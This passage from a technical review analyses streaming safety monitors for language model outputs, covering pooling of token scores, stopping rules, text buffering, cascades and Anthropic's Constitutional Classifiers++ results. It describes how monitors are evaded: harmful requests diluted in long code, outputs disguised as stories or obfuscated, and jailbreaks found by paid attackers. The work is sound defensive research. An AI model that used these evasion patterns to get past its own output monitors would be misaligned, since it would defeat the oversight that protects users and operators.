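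During generation, however, the monitor can pool only the tokens written so far. With T = 5, the pooled score of series A is 1.07 just after "bomb", because only three harmless tokens come before it. A threshold of 0 would end the answer there. A threshold of 1.1 would let A continue but not stop B until token 9. A pooling method that works well on finished texts can therefore cause early refusals when a monitor applies it at every token.

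Attention pooling learns two lists of numbers, q and v. The first determines a token's influence and the second its score:

pooled score = Σ exp(q · aₜ) · (v · aₜ) / Σ exp(q · aₜ)

A word can therefore have a high score but little influence. In one example from McKenzie and colleagues, the word "jammer" scores high, but the probe gives more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classifies the text as low-stakes. In a text about laundering money, the words "money" and "launder" have high scores and high weights.

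Attention did best on McKenzie and colleagues' development data, and softmax was slightly ahead on the test data, with the plain mean close behind. Using only the last token worked poorly throughout. Taking the highest token score or the highest window average came close to the best methods only on a set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that recognising high stakes usually depends on the whole conversation.

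The attention probe was still sensitive to single words despite its learned weights. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". Harmless text can also hide a risk. The score dropped when a request for a Barcelona itinerary came before one for instructions on harassing people.

### Pooling over very long texts

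Pooling over the whole text brings back the dilution problem. Suppose an answer begins with 200 harmless tokens at a logit of −3, followed by harmful tokens at a logit of 2. With softmax pooling at T = 5, it takes 111 harmful tokens to lift the pooled score above 0, compared with only ten for a 16-token window.

Learned attention can give harmless tokens a much smaller weight, but many small weights add up. If a harmless token had one ten-thousandth of the weight of a harmful one, 900,000 harmless tokens would together count 90 times as much as one harmful token.

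Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts of about this length. They hid requests for help with cyberattacks in large amounts of code, and used harmless coding requests of similar length for comparison. Except in the last row, the probes were trained only on much shorter prompts.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all token scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
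| Attention over the whole text | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest value of a moving average (weight 0.5) | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest-scoring token for each learned criterion | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention over the whole text, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The first two methods miss most attacks because the harmless code dilutes them. The next two find nearly all of them but raise many false alarms, probably because a longer text has more chances to produce a high value. Attention within short windows avoids most of the missed attacks and false alarms. Training on long prompts works about as well but costs 22 times as much.

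Windowed attention still depends on good token scores. It missed 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as part of a story. The experiment also tested prompts rather than answers. Most answers are far shorter than 900,000 tokens, so pooling over the whole text would usually hurt detection less in an output monitor than it did here.

### Context, delay and cost compared

A single monitor can combine several of these designs. PGuard, for example, checks tokens during generation but learns from labels on longer segments of text, applied near the end of each segment. The main differences between the designs are:

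| Design | Evidence behind a decision | Distance between checks | Extra computation | Main risk in long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks (SentGuard) | Request and full prefix | About ten tokens | A separate guard model, 16 checks per 160 tokens | More checks, so more chances of a false alarm |
| Checkpoints | Request and full prefix | Set by the operator | A separate classifier, used a few times | Harm that starts between checks |
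| Learned memory (PGuard) | Current activations and the state | One to ten tokens | At most 2.9% fewer tokens per second | Early details may fade from the state |
| Attention over the whole text | Activations at all tokens so far | One token | A small probe | Dilution of short harmful passages |
| Attention within windows | Activations at the last ten tokens | One token | A small probe | More windows, so more chances of a false alarm |

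SentGuard's average false-alarm rate is 7.4%. If every answer had 16 chunks and errors were independent, that would be about 0.5% per chunk, and a harmless answer of 2,000 tokens, or about 200 chunks, would have a 62% chance of being wrongly stopped. Errors in neighbouring chunks probably coincide, so the real figure should be lower, but neither Yu and colleagues nor *PGuard* reports false alarms by answer length. SentGuard's training texts were also no longer than 2,048 tokens. Before using either monitor for long answers, an operator could group a sample of harmless answers by length, as Garg and colleagues did, and count the wrong stops in each group.

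## What waiting for more evidence costs, and how deployed systems respond

A monitor that waits for a second flag, a full window or the end of a sentence lets more text through before it acts. Some kinds of harm never produce enough high scores to trigger it. Operators can reduce these problems by holding text back before showing it, by setting different thresholds for different harms, or by passing suspicious answers to a more accurate monitor instead of cutting them off.

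### Text the user sees before the stop

Sharma and colleagues tested whether their output monitor stopped answers too late. They took 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. Together, the output monitor and a separate classifier that reads the prompt blocked 96.70% of the attempts. Where only the output monitor had caught the attack, the researchers cut the answer off at the first token above the threshold. A language model then compared the text before the cut with an unrestricted model's answer to the same question, and classified 117 of the shortened answers as harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

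About 330 attempts got past both classifiers, so counting the late stops as failures would raise the total by roughly a third. The output monitor's own rate of late stops must be higher than 1.17%, because the 10,000 attempts include those that the prompt classifier blocked. Sharma and colleagues do not report how many attacks only the output monitor caught. If it caught 1,000, it stopped about 12% of them too late, and if it caught 3,000, about 4%.

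The monitor in this test used the single-token rule. With the same scores and threshold, a moving average or a flag count would have stopped each answer at the same token or later. The test also covered only long technical instructions, not short harms such as a leaked password.

A programming error in an earlier version of the system lengthened the delay between flagging an answer and stopping it. Sharma and colleagues had invited outsiders to attack this prototype for rewards of up to $15,000, and one participant's report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field. The investigation found that the output monitor had flagged the harmful content, but the error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 95 words, after the flag. Cunningham and colleagues also found infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks, and they recommend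 testing the complete system as well as the classifier.

The user's exposure therefore depends on more than the detection delay. If d is the detection delay, r the number of tokens the system releases between the alarm and the actual stop, and b the number of tokens it holds back before display, then

harmful tokens shown ≈ max(0, d + r − b)

With a detection delay of 17 tokens and no buffer, the user sees about 17 harmful tokens. The fault would have raised that to as many as 145.

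Training affects d as well. Zibakhsh and colleagues trained their intermediate design, which shares the lower half of the generating model, with and without onset labels from a teacher model. It caught 85.0% of harmful answers with a median delay of 25 tokens without the labels, and 83.6% with a median delay of 5 tokens with them. The version without labels was trained only once, but the comparison shows that two monitors with nearly the same detection rate can expose users to very different amounts of text.

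### Answers that produce the same scores

In series A, the harmless sentence about a wartime bomb, one token has a logit of 4 and all the others are at −2 or below. Suppose another answer reveals the code to someone's front door in its fourth token, and the monitor gives it the same ten logits. A moving average, a flag count, CUSUM and an e-process each compute the same value for both answers, so each rule must either stop both or let both continue.

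More elaborate rules cannot escape this limit, because a stopping rule receives only the scores. The invented figures below show what it means for an operator:

| Pattern of scores | Share of harmless answers | Share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| No high scores | 97% | 5% |
| One isolated spike | 2.5% | 10% |
| A long run of high scores | 0.5% | 85% |

A rule that stops an answer only after a long run of harm signals has a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and misses 15% of harmful answers. If the rule also stops answers with isolated spikes, the miss rate falls to 5% and the false-alarm rate rises to 3%. With 100 harmful answers among 100,000, the second rule catches ten more of them and interrupts about 2,500 more harmless ones. Accumulating signals amounts to choosing the first rule, which is reasonable if missing one harmful answer with an isolated spike does less damage than interrupting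 250 harmless answers.

The monitor needs information beyond its scores to separate the two kinds of spike. It could read the user's request, wait for the words that follow, or have a better classifier read the text.

### Harm that never raises the average

The first row of the table contains harmful answers that no rule could catch without stopping nearly every answer. Some spread harmful details so thinly that no stretch of text has a high average score. A count that never drops old signals would eventually register these details, but it also penalises long harmless answers. Other answers express the harm in language that the monitor scores as harmless, so there is no evidence to add up.

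Such disguises can also damage the answer. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two attacks that break up the request and obscure the output. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. They expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less, so the loss of quality is not dependable protection. They responded by having the monitor read the prompt together with the answer.

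### Holding text back

A system that checks text before releasing it can at least hide the part that triggers the alarm. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that scores each token before releasing it. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, analyses checking before release with a simpler tool, a matcher that looks for fixed text patterns. Each rule has two patterns and applies once both have appeared anywhere in the answer. The system passes each new chunk to the matcher and releases it only if no rule applies.

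The matcher saves its progress instead of rereading the whole answer. Frost proves that it withholds the same chunk as a reference version that rereads everything, however the text is divided. The two versions also agreed in all 101,653 test cases with the company's own rules and all 100,345 with a public set. Checking an answer of 16,384 characters in chunks of 64 took about 30 milliseconds in total.

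The proof guarantees that the system follows its rules, but not that the rules describe harm well. Fixed patterns miss paraphrases and disguised text, and Frost did not measure how much harm the matcher catches. He also founded the company that uses it, and nobody outside the company had reproduced the results.

Even an exact matcher can stop too early. A rule for the whole word "shape" matches as soon as a chunk ends in "shape", although the next letter might turn it into "shapes". A learned monitor may likewise act on "Someone hid a bomb" before the date appears.

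Withholding only the latest chunk works less well when the decision depends on accumulated evidence. In Frost's system, the user may have seen the first of the two patterns several chunks earlier. In the earlier CUSUM example, the harm in series B begins at token 3, but the alarm is triggered at token 6. A system that withholds one token at a time has by then shown tokens 3 to 5, and would need to hold back three more tokens to hide them.

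A fixed buffer delays the display by the same amount throughout the answer. At 40 tokens per second, a 17-token buffer adds about 0.4 seconds and a 128-token buffer adds 3.2 seconds. The operator has to base the buffer length on the slowest detections that matter, not on the median detection delay.

With CUSUM, the system could adapt its buffer to the evidence. It would display text while the running total is zero and hold back everything since the last zero while the total is positive. In series B, it would show tokens 1 and 2, hold tokens 3 to 6 and then stop, so the user would see none of the harm. In series A, it would hold "bomb" and the next word and release both at token 6, when the total returns to zero. But in a harmless text on a sensitive subject, the total might stay slightly positive for paragraphs and freeze the display. The operator would have to limit the wait, and the system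 could then display some harmful text when the limit expires.

### Setting different thresholds for different harms

An isolated high score may justify stopping an answer if it concerns a leaked password, but not if it concerns a word in a history lesson. To treat the two differently, a monitor needs a separate score for each kind of harm. The operator could then stop at the first high score for leaked passwords and require sustained evidence for dangerous instructions. Frost's patterns might work for harms with a fixed written form, such as an access key. However, false alarms add up across categories, so if an operator accepts a rate of 0.1% for each of five categories, the monitor could interrupt up to 0.5% of harmless answers.

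Kramár and colleagues make such priorities explicit when they set the threshold of their probe for cyberattack requests. They minimise a weighted average of error rates on several datasets. False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks 2. They give ordinary prompts so much weight because real attacks are very rare.

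The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of the harmless security questions, and it missed 8.6% of short attacks. With these weights, security professionals bear most of the false alarms, and an average over all users hides this difference. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers for chemical weapons were just as uneven, wrongly flagging 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions.

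Setting a threshold to put safety first can make a service unusable. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues opened to attackers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

### Escalating instead of refusing

A cascade avoids part of this dilemma. A first monitor that needs little computation checks all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate one, so its false alarms use extra computation instead of interrupting the user. The first monitor can therefore use a low threshold, which also makes it more sensitive to short harmful passages. In the simplified example with a 16-token window, lowering the threshold from 0 to −2 reduces the minimum number of harmful tokens needed to trigger the monitor from nine to three.

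The invented figures in the table of score patterns illustrate the possible gain from a second check. Suppose the first monitor escalates both isolated spikes and long runs. Out of 100,000 answers, it would escalate about 3,000 harmless and 95 harmful ones. If the second monitor flags 2% of those harmless answers and 95% of the harmful ones, the system raises about 60 false alarms and catches about 90 harmful answers. The rule that stopped long runs without a second check raised 500 false alarms and caught 85 harmful answers.

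This calculation assumes that the second monitor does not make the same mistakes as the first. If both react to technical vocabulary, the second will confirm far more than 2% of the harmless cases. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. Averaging the logits of the probe and a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging those of two separate classifiers.

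McKenzie and colleagues found that a cascade combining a probe with a second monitor detected high-stakes conversations better than either did alone, across a range of computing budgets. This was true even when the second monitor was a small fine-tuned model that performed worse on its own than the probe, apparently because the two detected different things.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower one, blocks it if the score is above the upper one, and consults a language model if the score falls between them. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of prompts gave a lower weighted error than using either Flash or the probe for every prompt, although the margins of error are wide. Consulting it much more often made the results worse. A score above the upper threshold still blocks a prompt without a check by the language model,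 so the system protects less against confident mistakes by the probe.

A cascade can't catch harm that its first monitor doesn't escalate. If the first monitor escalates 95% of harmful answers and the second confirms 95% of those, the system catches about 90%. The second check also takes time, and text may keep reaching the user in the meantime unless the system holds it back.

### The system in Constitutional Classifiers++

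Cunningham and colleagues combine smoothing with escalation in a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe with a moving average checks every exchange while the model writes. If its score crosses a threshold, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier

Suppose a harmless toxicology lecture raises the probe's smoothed logit to 2, and the classifier gives it a logit of −4. The final logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so with a final threshold of 0 the monitor would let the answer continue. If the classifier's logit were 1, the final logit would be 1.55 and the monitor would stop the answer. The numbers and threshold in this example are invented.

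The researchers ran the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which it recorded decisions without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the complete system would have refused 0.05%, so more than 99% of escalations would have had no visible effect.

In a separate trial, paid attackers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which the researchers define as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found a way to get all eight answers at that level of detail. The definition suits the long technical instructions the system is meant to block, but it is of little use for measuring short harms, because an attack that extracted one dangerous fact would not count.

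### Where the improvement came from

The refusal rate looks like a large improvement on the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a general audience, calls it an 87% drop. But smoothing cannot explain most of that drop, as the paper's own comparison of four systems makes clear:

| System | Model it protects | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities |
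|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade without a probe | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a smoothed probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The first row is Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the 2025 design, which already refused only 0.073% of exchanges. The cascade without a probe refused 0.036%. Refusals had therefore fallen by about 90% from the original 2025 figure before the researchers added the smoothed probe, and they rose by 14 per 100,000 exchanges in the final system.

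This does not show that smoothing causes refusals either, because the systems protected different models and probably received different traffic. According to one part of the paper, the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment, but another part gives a full month of shadow deployment for the final system. The better evidence for smoothing is the experiment described earlier, in which probes trained with it missed fewer attacks at the same refusal rate.

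The 2025 figure is the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the new system refused. The increase amounts to about 19 conversations and has a margin of error of roughly 0.17 percentage points. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper does not separate harmless queries from harmful ones. Some of these refusals were presumably correct, which would make the false-alarm rate even lower.

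The cost saving is much clearer. In the cascade without a probe, the first classifier accounted for 21.4 of the 27.8 cost units, or about 77%. The second classifier, which checked about 10% of traffic, accounted for the other 6.4. Replacing the first classifier with a probe that adds almost no cost removes the 21.4 units, and reducing escalations from 10% to 5.5% cuts the 6.4 units to 3.5, which matches the reported total. According to Anthropic, the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Smoothing may have helped reduce escalations, but the comparison does not isolate its effect.

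The security results are too sparse to rank the two cascades. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would lead to 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, attackers would find one or none about half the time, so a single discovery would be unsurprising even if the new system were no safer. The two cascades were tested under similar rules. For both, the researchers had replaced four of the eight questions and increased the rewards for attacks that work on many questions, which makes comparisons with the two older systems harder.

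A bounty programme can also miss jailbreaks. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Why published results are hard to compare

Most studies test a complete monitor, including its stopping rule, so a difference in results may come from that rule or from the rest of the monitor. Zibakhsh and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 tokens for their design and 17 for Qwen's monitor at the stricter false-alarm limit. They point out that Qwen's monitor waits for two unsafe tokens in a row, while theirs stops at the first. Part of the gap may therefore disappear if both monitors use the same stopping rule.

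Researchers also sometimes have to invent a stopping rule for a competing monitor. *ADTGuard* compares its monitor with SIREN, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations, by checking SIREN's score on every prefix. SIREN's developers did not evaluate it this way, so a poor result might reflect the added rule as much as the classifier.

Definitions of "early" differ even more. Suppose a harmful answer has 400 tokens, the harm begins at token 20, and the first harmful sentence ends at token 40. Four existing measures would judge three possible stops as follows:

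| Measure | Stop at token 5 | Stop at token 38 | Stop at token 390 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the answer generated (*PGuard*) | 1% | 9.5% | 97.5% |
| Position relative to the onset (Fang and colleagues) | premature | 18 tokens after | 370 tokens after |
| On time or late (Kavumba and colleagues) | on time | on time | late |
| An alarm at any token (*ADTGuard*, Cunningham and colleagues) | success | success | success |

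Under the last measure, an alarm ten tokens before the end counts the same as one at the onset. *ADTGuard* acknowledges that its streaming score therefore does not show how early the monitor intervenes. Cunningham and colleagues' trial with paid attackers is probably stricter about late alarms than their comparison of probes, because the attackers could submit any text they received before a stop.

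Alarm times given as percentages of an answer are also hard to translate into exposure. *PGuard* reports that 86.3% of the harmful answers it detected triggered an alarm within the first 10% of the text, which could be up to 20 tokens in a 200-token answer or 200 tokens in a 2,000-token answer. The figure excludes harmful answers the monitor missed, and it does not show whether the alarm came before any harmful text appeared or soon after.

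Yu and colleagues measure delay in chunks instead. On their own StreamSafe benchmark, SentGuard caught 89.8% of harmful answers within two chunks and 99.8% within six. The acceptable delay therefore determines whether the monitor looks almost perfect or misses about one harmful answer in ten.

The papers also measure false-alarm rates in different units. Yu and colleagues count a harmless answer as a false alarm if the monitor flags any of its prefixes, which is what matters to a user. Itkin's false-alarm limit for hallucination detectors is per token, which is far less strict.

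Many of these differences stem from a shortage of suitable labels. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) notes that most safety benchmarks have only one label per answer. Labelling individual tokens does not fully solve the problem, because words that are harmless on their own can be harmful in combination, and it is then unclear which of them to label.

The report introduces SingStreamBench, a manually checked benchmark that joins harmless openings to harmful continuations and includes comparable answers that stay harmless. Some openings contain long background passages or disclaimers, to test whether these delay an alarm. Because the point of transition is known, researchers can use the same texts to measure how long a monitor takes to detect harm and whether it stops an answer before the harm begins. However, the joins might be more abrupt than a natural change of direction, and a monitor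 could learn to react to the break itself.
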